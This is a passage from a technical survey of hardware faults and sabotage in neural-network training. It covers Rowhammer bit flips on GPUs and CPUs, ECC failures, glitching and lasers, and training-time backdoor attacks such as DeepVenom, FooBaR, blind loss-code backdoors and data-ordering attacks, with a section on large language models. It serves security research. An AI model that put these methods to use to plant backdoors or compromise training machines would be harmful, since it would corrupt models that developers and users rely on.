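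Altenbernd and colleagues call their fault rates stress tests. At ByteDance's rate of incidents, a job on 10,000 GPUs would run for tens of thousands of steps between incidents if each step took ten seconds. But a single incident on a defective GPU can involve many errors. Dense injected faults are a poor model of a run whose operator removes bad GPUs quickly, but are more realistic for a run that keeps one for weeks.

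How often faults occur also affects estimates of the lasting damage from each one. In their longest runs, of 10,000 steps, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault about every 100 steps and let each last one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. They calculate that each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. These runs don't support their conclusion that even isolated errors can have lasting effects, because each new fault may have arrived before the run had recovered from the last. When they injected a single fault for one step, the loss 500 steps later was indistinguishable from normal, but after a fault that lasted nine steps it was still 0.05 higher.

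### Damage that the loss does not show

A model with a normal loss can still be worse at particular tasks. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of their larger GPT-2 models on filling in missing words in children's stories and working out what a pronoun refers to. Models from spike-and-recover and gradual-drift runs did worse than fault-free ones on both tasks, despite near-normal perplexity. This is only a warning sign, because models of that size are weak at such tasks and fault-free models also differ from one another. The fine-tuned models of Ma and colleagues mostly showed no such decline, but they were exposed to faults only during a short fine-tuning run, not throughout pre-training.

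The loss is an average over all the words in a text, so a narrow failure may barely change it. Suppose an ability matters for one word in a thousand, and a fault raises the loss on those words by 1, which cuts the probability the model gives to the right word by almost two thirds. The average loss rises by 0.001, less than the variation between fault-free runs with different starting weights. A benchmark would reveal the failure only if it tested that ability.

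## Can an attacker cause faults in a training machine?

Researchers have flipped bits in the memory of four types of Nvidia workstation GPU by running an ordinary program on the GPU. They have not succeeded in doing this on the data-centre GPUs that large training runs mostly use, and none of their experiments flipped bits in a model during training. Other ways of causing faults work on more kinds of chip, but they require administrator rights or physical access to the device.

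### How one program flips another program's bits

Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory recharges every row dozens of times a second. The memory must activate a row before a program can read it, and each activation slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows. A Rowhammer attacker activates the rows beside the victim's so often between two recharges that some of the victim's bits flip. The attacker needs only a program whose own data lies nearby, not permission to read or write the victim's data.

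Memory makers responded with target row refresh. The chip detects rows that a program activates suspiciously often and recharges the neighbouring rows early. But it can track only a few rows at once, so attackers also activate decoy rows to make it miss the ones used in the attack. This method has worked repeatedly on the memory that ordinary processors (CPUs) use.

In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used such flips to plant a backdoor in image classifiers on an Intel desktop machine, where the CPU shares its memory with a built-in graphics chip. The attacking program ran on the CPU. It moved chosen weights to places in memory where it could produce the right flips, then caused those flips before the graphics chip used the model. The attack success rate averaged 88.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%.

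This attacker's program could pause the victim's process, though, which Linux normally allows only the same user or an administrator to do. The attack also relied on weights that stay the same after loading, whereas a training run rewrites them at every step. A training server usually keeps the weights in the GPU's own memory, so hammering the CPU's memory doesn't affect them. Hammering could still alter training examples waiting to be copied to the GPU.

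### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands

GPU memory takes longer than CPU memory to answer each request, which limits how fast one thread of a program can hammer it, and Nvidia doesn't publish how addresses map to rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) overcame these obstacles by hammering from many threads at once and working out the mapping from timing differences. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 graphics memory, the attack produced eight bit flips across four memory banks (blocks of memory that work independently) with ECC off. Flipping the top exponent bit of one 16-bit weight cut the accuracy of trained image classifiers by 56% to 80%.

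The attack requires the attacker's and the victim's data to be in the same memory bank of the same GPU. That can happen when a cloud provider lets several customers take turns on one GPU. It doesn't happen to customers who rent whole GPUs, as those who run large training jobs usually do.

Three more attacks followed within a year, and the best of them reached 758 flips per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then raised the rate to between about 72,000 and 377,000 on four workstation cards with ECC off. On these cards, even the weakest cells need between 12,300 and 15,800 activations to flip, and GPUHammer's pattern delivered only about 17,000 between recharges. GPUThor delivers up to 110,000. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the victim, but GPUThor concentrates on the rows next to the victim. It also exploits the fact that target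 row refresh acts less often than researchers had assumed.

The figures per gigabyte are extrapolated from four banks on each card, which together hold a quarter or half a gigabyte. The widely quoted improvement of 23,500 times compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, the improvement was 143 times on the A5000 and 2,602 times on the A6000.

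### Why error correction used to be enough

The common version of ECC, which covers each small group of data bits separately, is called single-error correction and double-error detection. In the standard design, any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. What happens after a flip follows from that distance:

- After one flip, the stored pattern is one change away from the right valid pattern and at least three away from any other. The hardware restores the right one.
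- After two flips, the pattern may be equally far from several valid ones. The hardware reports an error but can't repair it.
- After three flips, the pattern can be one change away from a wrong valid pattern. The hardware then "repairs" a fourth bit, records a successful correction and passes on wrong data.

Lin and colleagues infer that Nvidia's cards apply ECC to 16 bytes at a time, so an attacker needs at least two flips in the same 16 bytes. If n flips fall at random among W such groups, the expected number of pairs in one group is about n²/2W. For GPUHammer's eight flips, that is about one in a million. Even at 758 flips per gigabyte, an attacker who hammered all 48 gigabytes of an A6000 would expect only about 0.2 pairs. ECC was therefore a sound defence against the attacks that existed.

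But the expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips. The next table compares the double flips in the GPUThor experiments with the number that this formula predicts:

| GPU | Flips in four banks | Double flips found | Double flips expected by chance | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 306 | 266 | 2 |
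| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 53 | 49 | 0 |

Most of the 387 double flips happened by chance, so an attack that causes enough flips will defeat this kind of ECC without targeting particular pairs of bits.

### What happens with error correction switched on

The counts in the table come from cards with ECC off, so they show what ECC would have failed to correct. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) wrongly reports the 387 double and two triple flips as results with ECC on. Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards gave them no way to enable it. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected.

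A detected double flip stops every program on these cards, and the GPU then needs a reset. The A6000 had about one such error per hour of hammering. With a typical repair time of 0.3 hours, the machine would be down for about five and a half hours a day. This would seriously disrupt a training run but would not corrupt the model. The triple flip is more dangerous to the model because it raises no alarm, but it occurred only once in about four days of hammering, so its frequency can only be estimated roughly.

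The bigger risk is that the attacker takes over the whole machine. A GPU keeps page tables, which record the parts of memory that each program may use. An attacker's program that flips bits in a page table can gain access to the rest of the GPU's memory and then to the host computer's. With ECC off, this took 1.1 minutes on the A6000, down from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's pattern. With ECC on, the attack took under two minutes after four days of preparation.

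Another barrier is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The takeover that used double flips worked only with the IOMMU off and had to finish in the roughly 10 milliseconds before the driver killed the program. The takeover that used the triple flip worked even with the IOMMU on.

An attacker who becomes administrator in this way can edit the training code, the data or the checkpoints directly, and no longer needs to flip bits in weights. Renting a whole GPU doesn't prevent this, because the hostile program may be part of the customer's own job. The Next Web gives the example of a package that a training script downloads.

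### What is known about data-centre GPUs

The GPUs in large training clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the memory chips sit in stacks close to the processor. So far, every reported attempt to flip bits on such a GPU has failed:

| Who tested | GPU or memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer team | A100, with HBM | no flips |
| GPUThor team | A30, with HBM2 | no flips |
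| Nvidia | cards with HBM2e | no flips |

The first result comes from GPUHammer's website, and the third comes secondhand from The Next Web. The GPUThor team also found no bit flips on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards that use graphics memory instead of HBM. Neither team reports testing an H100 or any later GPU with HBM, so the GPUs used for the newest large models remain largely untested.

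These failures are encouraging, but they don't prove immunity. Lin and colleagues developed their pattern for the memory on the workstation cards, and a different version of target row refresh may need a different pattern. They tried only about one gigabyte of the A30's memory. HBM cells are also physically vulnerable. The GPUHammer paper cites test-rig experiments in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip at about 20,000 activations. GPUThor reaches several times that number on graphics memory. If an attacker could reach the same rate on HBM, only the chip's countermeasures would prevent bit flips, and attackers have got past such countermeasures before.

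The tests also cover very few GPUs, because manufacturers solder GPU memory to the board and researchers can't swap in other modules as they do with CPU memory. An RTX 3080 showed no bit flips in the GPUHammer tests, and the team suggests that the memory vendor, the individual chip or the temperature might explain the difference. For the same reasons, finding no flips in one A100 is weak evidence that another is safe.

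The A100 and later server GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that hit it, but they use the same class of ECC, so a triple flip would still get past it. The paper's claim about a takeover on the A100 depends on such a flip, and nobody in these studies has produced even a single flip on that GPU. Some press reports overstate the claim, such as The Next Web's, which passes on a report that a takeover "can still work" on the A100. Newer memory, such as HBM3, adds another layer of error correction inside the memory chips, which hides more flips, but attackers have already beaten a similar layer in DDR5, the newest common type of CPU memory.

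### What Nvidia recommends

After GPUHammer, Nvidia advised customers to make sure ECC was on, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported. On cards with GDDR6, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which gives users a reason to leave it off.

Nvidia changed its advice in August 2026, after GPUThor. According to a summary by OSG (2026), an organisation that pools computing capacity for research, Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, reviewing who shares each GPU, and using data-centre products where the stakes are higher. It also tells administrators to watch for corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets, and memory rows that the card has taken out of service. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

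Monitoring corrected errors is worthwhile, since thousands on one card would be a strong sign of an attack. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. A card also retires a row only after ECC detects an error it can't correct, so checking for retired rows won't reveal a silent triple flip. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is activated and recharges its neighbours before their bits flip, but both require new hardware. For someone who trains on today's cards, the most useful precaution is not to share a GPU with strangers or run untrusted code on it.

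### Changing the voltage or clock from software

Many accidental faults come from worn circuits whose signals arrive too late for the clock. An attacker can produce the same failure in a healthy chip by lowering its supply voltage, which slows the signals, or by raising its clock frequency, which leaves them less time. Many processors let software adjust both to save power, but normally only the administrator can use these controls.

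The best-known demonstration of such an attack is Plundervolt, published in 2020. It used software to lower the voltage of Intel processors until multiplications came out wrong inside an enclave, a protected area meant to keep data safe even from the machine's administrator. Intel responded with updates that lock the voltage at its default setting.

On an ordinary training server, this route adds little danger, because anyone with the rights it requires can already change the weights directly and far more precisely. It matters for a customer who doesn't trust the operator and relies on hardware protection to keep the operator out. The operator could use the power and clock settings to undermine that protection.

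### Attackers with the device in their hands

The physical methods introduced earlier range from crude clock and voltage glitches to lasers, which are precise and reliably reproduce the same fault. Breier and colleagues note that attackers normally use glitches to change which instructions a program runs, rather than to alter a chosen number. Electromagnetic pulses can be more exact, and experiments have used them to set and clear individual memory cells.

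Researchers have carried out such attacks on neural networks, but on small devices. In 2018, Breier and others aimed a laser at a microcontroller as it computed a network's activation functions, the simple formulas that each artificial neuron applies to its result. The fault inverted the output of two common functions and forced the output of a third to zero. In the paper *SNIFF*, they only simulated bit flips in software.

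A data-centre GPU would be a much harder target. It sits under a large cooler in a locked building, and an attacker would have to time the pulse to hit one calculation among a vast number running in parallel. Physical attacks are more plausible against a small device that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, such as a sensor or a camera, because its owner can take it to a workbench.

### What protection on the device costs

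Breier and colleagues compare several defences against faults that make a processor skip instructions:

| Defence | Time | Chip area or memory | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| N copies of the circuit | no extra | N times as much | up to N − 1 faults |
| N runs on one circuit | N times as long | no extra | up to N − 1 faults |
| Software encoding | 75% more | about 65,000% more | any number of skips, if no two are consecutive |
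| Hardware sensor | no extra | about 1.1% more | detects 97% of laser and 100% of electromagnetic injections |

They assume that the network is already trained and that the attacker disturbs its classifications, so these figures don't measure what it takes to protect training.

Redundancy is the simplest defence, but running everything twice would have added another 20.7 million GPU hours to the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier. Repetition is also a poor defence against Rowhammer, because if a weight has already changed in memory, both runs read the same wrong weight and produce the same result. Repetition works better against a glitch during the calculation, especially if the runs happen at random times, because the attacker then has to hit the same instruction in each run.

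Software encoding replaces arithmetic with look-ups in a table whose entries include extra bits for detecting errors. On a small processor, a protected multiplication takes seven clock cycles instead of four, an increase of 75%. The table needs an entry for every pair of inputs, so 8-bit codes require 65,536 entries, or about 65 kilobytes, for each type of operation. The 16-bit numbers used in most training would require more than four billion entries, or about 8.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. That rules the method out for ordinary training, even without the extra bits. Other defences rewrite vulnerable instructions or rearrange the data inside them, but Breier and colleagues see no straightforward way to apply these to deep networks.

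Hardware sensors are by far the cheapest option. They detect sudden voltage changes on the chip's surface and raise an alarm, without any change to the network's design. A detection rate of 97% would make repeated laser attacks risky. If the misses were independent, an attacker would get two injections past the sensor less than once in a thousand attempts. But the misses may not be independent, because the detection rate depends on the laser's settings, and an attacker with a spare device could look for settings that the sensor misses. The sensor would probably not detect Rowhammer, since the attacking program only reads memory and never sends a pulse into the chip.

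## Can faults during training plant a backdoor?

Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers by causing faults during training, but most simulated the faults in software. Only one of the attacks described here ran from start to finish on real memory, on desktop computers that trained models on the CPU.

Accidental errors usually fade because they raise the loss on ordinary data, so later training steps correct them. A backdoor hardly changes that loss, so later steps do little to remove it. A brief fault can therefore cause a lasting change in the model's behaviour.

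### Silencing neurons for one class

An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x + b, where w holds the neuron's weights and b is an adjustable offset called the bias. Many image networks then apply a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On a small processor, the code for ReLU contains a jump. If an attacker makes the processor skip it, the output is always 0.

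*FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021) uses this fault only while the network trains on images of one class, such as the digit 8. The faulted neurons output 0 for those images, but the correct label is still 8, so the later layers learn to output 8 when those neurons output 0. The attacker injects the fault for only some of the images in the class (half in the experiments), because a network that never processed an 8 normally would not learn to recognise one, and an ordinary test would reveal the problem.

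In the simplest case, the attacker silences a whole layer. The next layer then receives only zeros, so the network's output depends only on the biases of the later layers. During training, these zeros are paired with the label 8, so the biases adjust to produce that output. After training, the network classifies any input that silences the layer as 8.

### Finding an input that reproduces the silence

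The attacker doesn't need to fault the finished model. They look for an input x that silences the same neurons naturally, which means that w·x + b ≤ 0 for every faulted neuron. Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and suppose that the attacker faulted two neurons, A and B. The conditions might be:

A: x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0

B: −3x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0

Suppose the attacker wants the image to resemble (0.8, 0.2). B's sum is −1.7, so B is already silent, but A's sum is 0.5. Raising x₂ to 0.45 brings A's sum down to 0 and leaves B's at −1.45, so both neurons are silent. Many other images also satisfy both conditions, so a filter that blocks one of them doesn't stop the attack.

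Each extra neuron adds a condition, and the conditions may conflict. If the attacker also faulted a neuron C with the condition x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 ≤ 0, there would be no solution, because A and B together require x₁ to be at least 0.22 and x₂ at least 0.16, so the sum of the two pixels must be at least 0.38.

Breier and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first hidden layer of their main network had 128 neurons. They trained 100 faulted models, one for each combination of ten target digits and ten shares of the layer to fault, from 10% to 100%. For each model, they tried to construct 12 images, ten of which had to resemble icons unrelated to digits. Solving the conditions for an image took between five seconds and a minute, and 34 of the 1,200 sets of conditions remained unsolved.

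With 25 or more neurons faulted, the attack success rate was 60% to 100%. (Twenty-five neurons is about 20% of the layer's 128, as the paper states elsewhere, though one passage gives 10%.) The faulted models classified 96.9% to 98% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with about 97.3% for a clean model, so an accuracy test would not distinguish them.

For comparison, Breier and colleagues constructed similar images for a clean network. The clean network also assigned many of these to a single class, but its mean confidence was reportedly below 10% in nine cases out of ten. That figure is puzzling because a ten-class network's top answer must have a confidence of at least 10%. This makes it hard to tell how differently the clean and faulted networks behaved.

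The attack was less flexible on a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The test network had five filters, each applied at 196 positions, so faulting one filter silenced 20% of the layer and added 196 conditions. These conditions are more likely to conflict because neighbouring positions share pixels. With one filter faulted, 8 of the 12 images worked (reported as 66%). With two filters faulted (40% of the layer), all 12 worked, and with three or more (60% and above), the solver found no images. These results cover only one target digit.

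### Larger networks and ordinary-looking photos

Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024), in *DeepBaR*, replace the solver with gradual optimisation, which also works on larger networks. They start from an ordinary photo and adjust it up to 200 times to reduce this quantity:

L = L_out + (1 − SSIM)

L_out is a penalty that falls to zero when every neuron in the faulted layer outputs 0. SSIM measures visual similarity and equals 1 when the altered photo is identical to the original. The resulting photo can look almost unchanged to a person while the network classifies it as, for example, a great grey owl.

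The team simulated the attack on three networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. They continued the training on the same photos and silenced a whole layer for 90% of the images in the target class. The success rate depended heavily on the depth of the layer and on the number of epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Network | Epochs | Early layer | Middle layer | Deep layer |
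|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 6.94% | 45.96% | 98.30% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 7.18% | 46.39% | 70.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 13.89% | 77.87% | 97.94% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1 | not tested | not tested | 3.80% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | not tested | not tested | 88.94% |

The paper's text gives 82.25% for ResNet-50 after ten epochs, but its table and introduction give 97.94%. None of the successful images for DenseNet-121 reached 10% confidence, which makes that result weaker than it looks. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues chose the 10% threshold because they reasoned that very uncertain answers would make a victim suspicious. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell by only 0.05 percentage points for VGG-19, but by about 1.7 points for ResNet-50 after one epoch.

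A more basic objection is that this attacker needs the finished model's weights and code to make the photos. Someone with that access can usually fool a clean network too, by making small, carefully chosen changes to an image. In the paper's own comparison, one method for fooling clean networks succeeded about 99% of the time on all three. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues argue that their method needs fewer attempts (200, against more than 1,000) and leaves less visible noise, but these gains are modest given the effort of disturbing a training run.

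### Flipping bits in the activations

In *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (2022), Cai, Zhang and Yao studied bit flips in memory instead of skipped instructions. They simulated flips in the activations of one image in each batch of 64, always an image from the target class. They chose an exponent bit whose flip changed the activations enough for the network to learn from the change, but not enough to derail training.

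After training, the attacker looks for a small patch that has the same effect when placed on an image. They try each pixel of the patch in black and in white, and keep the color that makes the model more confident in the target class. For this, the attacker only needs to send images to the trained model and read its confidence scores.

A patch covering about 1% of the image succeeded 99.9% to 100% of the time on five networks. On models trained without faults, the same search produced patches that worked less than 25% of the time, which is good evidence that the faults created the backdoor. Accuracy hardly changed on four of the networks but fell by 2.8 percentage points on the smallest, SqueezeNet.

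Cai and colleagues also profiled real DDR3 memory, the generation before DDR4. They found that some modules might not have enough weak cells at the same position within a memory page, the block in which an operating system allocates memory. In simulation, flips at scattered positions worked almost as well.

### How a flipped weight becomes permanent

When an attacker flips a weight in a deployed model, as Wang and colleagues did, reloading the model from disk removes the flip. But if the flip happens during training, the optimiser updates the flipped value like any other weight, and the run saves the result as part of the model.

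Suppose a weight is 0.02 and a flip in exponent bit 1 multiplies it by four, to 0.08. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a typical update from Adam (a close relative of AdamW) moves a weight by no more than about 0.00002, so reversing the flip would take about 3,000 updates in the same direction. If the flip barely affects the loss on clean data, the gradients are unlikely to move the weight back that consistently.

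In 2024, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, in *DeepVenom*, built a complete attack on this principle. The victim downloads a public model and fine-tunes all of it for a new task, such as recognising traffic signs. The attacker downloads the same model, obtains about 5% of the victim's data and rehearses the attack:

1. The attacker fine-tunes five copies of the model, each with a different random final layer, because the victim's final layer is unknown.
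2. In the layer just before the final one, the attacker picks out 20 to 100 neurons that respond much more strongly to the target class than to other classes.
3. The attacker designs a patch that activates these neurons when placed in the corner of any image.
4. The attacker searches for weight bits whose flips strengthen the patch's effect without reducing ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the change in a weight by its gradient gives a quick estimate of how each flip would alter the loss. The attacker then tests the most promising candidates on all five copies.
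5. The fine-tuning continues, and the attacker checks the patch every 100 steps. If its success rate has fallen below 97%, the attacker adds more flips to the plan.

The search uses only the three lowest exponent bits, where a flip changes a weight by a factor of 2, 4 or 16. Flips in higher exponent bits can wreck the model. Fine-tuning changes most weights so little that these three bits usually stay the same, so the flips planned in the rehearsal also work on the victim's copy. The attacker repeats the attack because the backdoor weakens as other weights change. The first round needs the most flips, and later rounds often need only one or two.

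| Model and task | Flips | Success with the patch alone | Success with patch and flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18, everyday objects | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% |
| ViT, 100 kinds of object | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% |

The average success rate was 97.8%, and average accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. But on the three ResNet tasks, the patch alone worked about half the time, so the flips account for only part of the success. The flips' contribution is clearest on ViT, a vision transformer, where the patch had almost no effect without them.

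The attack depends on the rehearsal resembling the victim's training. When the victim used a different optimiser and a higher learning rate, success on the house-number task fell to 58%. When the attacker had 1% of the victim's data instead of 5%, it fell to 47.8% on one of the two models tested and 40.2% on the other. Timing mattered much less, since on most tasks the attacker could begin at almost any point in the fine-tuning and never needed to know which class the victim's program was processing.

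Cai and colleagues carried out the attack with Rowhammer on two desktop machines, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4. Their program, which had no special privileges, first mapped the weak memory cells. It then used small timing differences in the processor's shared cache to detect when the victim's program was about to load each layer. Just before each load, it released memory pages with weak cells in the right places so that the operating system would reuse them for the victim's weights. It had to target the copy of the weights that lasts throughout training, because the victim's software clears its temporary copies at every step. More than 99% of the attempted flips succeeded.

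In a test on an Nvidia A40 GPU, the researchers changed the chosen bits in software rather than causing them to flip in GPU memory. The success rates stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the CPU results. The backdoor can therefore survive training on a GPU, but the test doesn't show that an attacker could cause the flips in GPU memory.

### An attack that doesn't need the victim's data

A follow-up from the same year, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *WBP*, removes the need to know the victim's task. The attacker needs only the public model and a few hundred images like those it originally learned from. The method looks for flips that push the model's internal representations of images with a patch away from those of clean images. It measures the separation between the two groups with this formula:

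distance² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are representations of clean images, y and y′ are representations of images with the patch, k measures how similar two representations are, and E is the average over pairs. The distance is large when representations are similar within each group but differ between the groups. If the flips separate the groups far enough, any final layer the victim adds will probably misclassify the images with the patch.

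The attack needed 27 to 65 flips on six networks, or 11 to 48 after the team removed those that contributed least. The smaller sets still succeeded 99.3% of the time on average, and 74.4% in the worst combination of network and training settings. These rates aren't comparable with DeepVenom's, because the attacker can't choose the class and any wrong answer counts as a success. Cai and colleagues mapped weak cells in DDR4 memory and planned to use the same Rowhammer techniques as DeepVenom, but they don't report separate success rates for real flips.

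### What the attacks require in practice

| Attack | Type of fault | What the attacker needs | Work on real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FooBaR | skipped instructions | timing by class, some of the finished weights | none |
| DeepBaR | skipped instructions | timing by class, the finished weights and code | none |
| 2022 feasibility study | flips in activations | timing by class, some knowledge of the network, access to query the finished model | DDR3 memory profiled |
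| DeepVenom | flips in weights | the public starting model, some of the victim's data, a shared machine | full attack on DDR3 and DDR4 |
| WBP | flips in weights | the public starting model, a shared machine | DDR4 memory profiled |

Timing faults by class is difficult in ordinary training. Training programs shuffle their data, so the attacker has to see each batch or predict the shuffling. With 1,000 equally common classes and batches of 64, only about 6% of batches contain any image from a given class. A GPU also processes the images in a batch together, so the attacker must disturb the calculations for one image without disturbing the rest.

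The number of faults needed is also an obstacle for the attacker. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and one of VGG-19's last convolutional layers produces 100,352 values per image. Silencing that layer for 90% of a class means forcing more than 100 million values to zero in each epoch. Even if one fault could silence the whole layer for an image, the attacker would need more than a thousand well-timed faults.

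Training on several GPUs makes the attack even harder, since an attacker who can disturb only one of eight GPUs reaches about an eighth of the images in the target class. That is far below the 50% in the FooBaR experiments and the 90% in DeepBaR's. Smaller shares may be enough, though, because the 2022 attack still worked when it altered one image in every tenth batch, which is less than 2% of the images in the target class on a task with ten equally common classes.

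Faults timed to coincide with training examples of a chosen class are most plausible on a small device that keeps learning after it is sold and processes one example at a time. The owner could show the device an object of that class and disturb the chip at that moment, without having to predict the contents of a shuffled batch.

Attacks on weights avoid the timing problem but need memory cells that flip in the right places. *ROBBIN* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on finished models, notes that the weak cells differ from device to device, so an attacker can't count on finding the ones a backdoor needs. A typical memory page contains 32,768 bits. If weak cells are at random positions and flip equally often in each direction, only about one in 65,000 matches a given target. DeepVenom needs a match for each of its 11 to 49 flips. Wang and colleagues map the available flips first and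 then design a backdoor around them, but they do this for a finished model, whose weights no longer change.

The processors in the two DeepVenom machines also don't support ECC memory. Servers normally have ECC memory, which would repair isolated bit flips like those DeepVenom uses.

In large runs, the attacker must also hit the right copy of the weights. If each worker keeps a full copy and the workers exchange only gradients, a flip in one copy stays on that worker, because every worker applies the same update to its own weights. The flip enters the finished model directly only if the run saves that copy. A flip in a 16-bit working copy lasts only until that copy is next refreshed from the master copy. Some large runs divide a single master copy among the workers. A flip in the master copy would spread to every worker, but the attacker would have to reach the machine that holds the chosen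 weight.

The GPUThor attack flips enough bits on some workstation GPUs that a version of DeepVenom is conceivable there. But an attacker who can use those flips to take over the whole machine has little reason to build a backdoor one bit at a time.

### Would it work on a large language model?

All five attacks target image classifiers, the largest of which have about 140 million weights, so they don't show whether faults during training can plant a backdoor in a large language model. The attacks on weights may also work on language models, because they worked on vision transformers, which have the same basic design as most language models. Many companies also fine-tune public language models at low learning rates, so an attacker would know the starting weights and could expect them to change little.

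Other features of language models make the attack harder. A classifier gives one answer per image, so the attacker only needs to push an image towards one class. A useful backdoor in a language model may have to produce a whole passage of text or a particular piece of code. Timing faults by class also has no clear meaning when a batch contains thousands of words and the model learns to predict each one.

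Whether a flip persists also depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. If a flip hits an original weight and the victim saves only the additional weights, the flip disappears when someone loads those onto a clean copy of the model. Some of its influence might remain, because the additional weights were trained while the flip was present, but none of these experiments measured that.

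Training a language model from scratch would be even harder to attack. The attacker would have no public model to test the attack on beforehand, and the weights would change far more than in fine-tuning, so a flip chosen in advance might no longer have the intended effect.

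## What can an attacker do through the training software or its operator?

Someone who can edit the training program does not need to disturb a chip or flip bits in memory as the DeepVenom attacker did. The hardware computes correctly, so repeating a step with the same software gives the same result. The loss and accuracy can also look normal.

### Changing the loss code

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who controls only the code that computes the loss. The attacker writes this code in advance and never sees the training data, the settings or the finished model.

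For each batch, the code computes the normal loss. It then copies the images, adds a trigger such as a small pattern of pixels, labels the copies with the attacker's chosen class and computes a second loss on them. The training program receives a weighted sum of the two:

L = αL_main + (1 − α)L_backdoor

The model would fail to learn one of the two tasks if α were badly chosen, and this attacker can't find a good value by trial and error. The code therefore uses the two gradients during training to pick the α between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose the main task's gradient has length 1, the backdoor's has length 3, and the two are at right angles. The squared length of the combination is α² + 9(1 − α)², which is smallest at α = 0.9. A small training step then lowers both losses by the same amount, despite the difference in gradient length.

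The attack made a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet classify 99% of photos containing a nine-pixel pattern as hens. Accuracy on ordinary photos was 65.3% with or without the attack. In a fine-tuned model, a single pixel was enough, and accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 0.2 percentage points.

Some of these backdoors don't require anyone to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using loss code that favoured one name. The model then classified 98% of reviews that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive, up from 53%, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The threat therefore extends beyond the image models that the fault attacks targeted, although this language model was a classifier and not a chatbot.

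Inspecting the dataset will not reveal the attack, because the altered examples exist only in memory while the step runs. The extra computation takes time, but the attacker can limit it to a tenth of the batches, and few users know exactly how long their run should take. Automated tests may also miss the attack. When the paper appeared, the tests in three popular code libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

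The same attack works in data augmentation, the code that randomly rotates, crops or recolours training images to add variety. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wrote a routine that rotated some images by 45 degrees and changed their labels to one class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the trained model put every rotated test image in that class. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% without the attack. The stored dataset is also clean in this attack, but anyone who inspected the augmented images would see the wrong labels, and a user who tested the model on tilted photos would notice the errors. Other versions of the attack do not change the labels.

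### Changing the order of the data

Training normally draws its examples in random order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can do damage by choosing the order, without altering any example.

The order of batches affects the result of training, even in a model with one weight θ. Suppose batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)² and batch B has ½(θ + 1)², so A pulls the weight towards 1 and B towards −1. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, θ goes to 0.1 and then to −0.01, whereas if B comes first, θ ends at +0.01. The difference is tiny because it is proportional to the square of the learning rate, but an attacker who orders thousands of batches can make such differences add up.

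The attacker trains a second, smaller model on the same data and uses it to sort the examples by estimated difficulty. Putting whole batches in a harmful order cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but hardly affected a classifier of news articles. When the batches were new in every epoch, this attack lowered the image models' accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Moving individual examples between batches reduced the image models to random guessing, which any user would notice.

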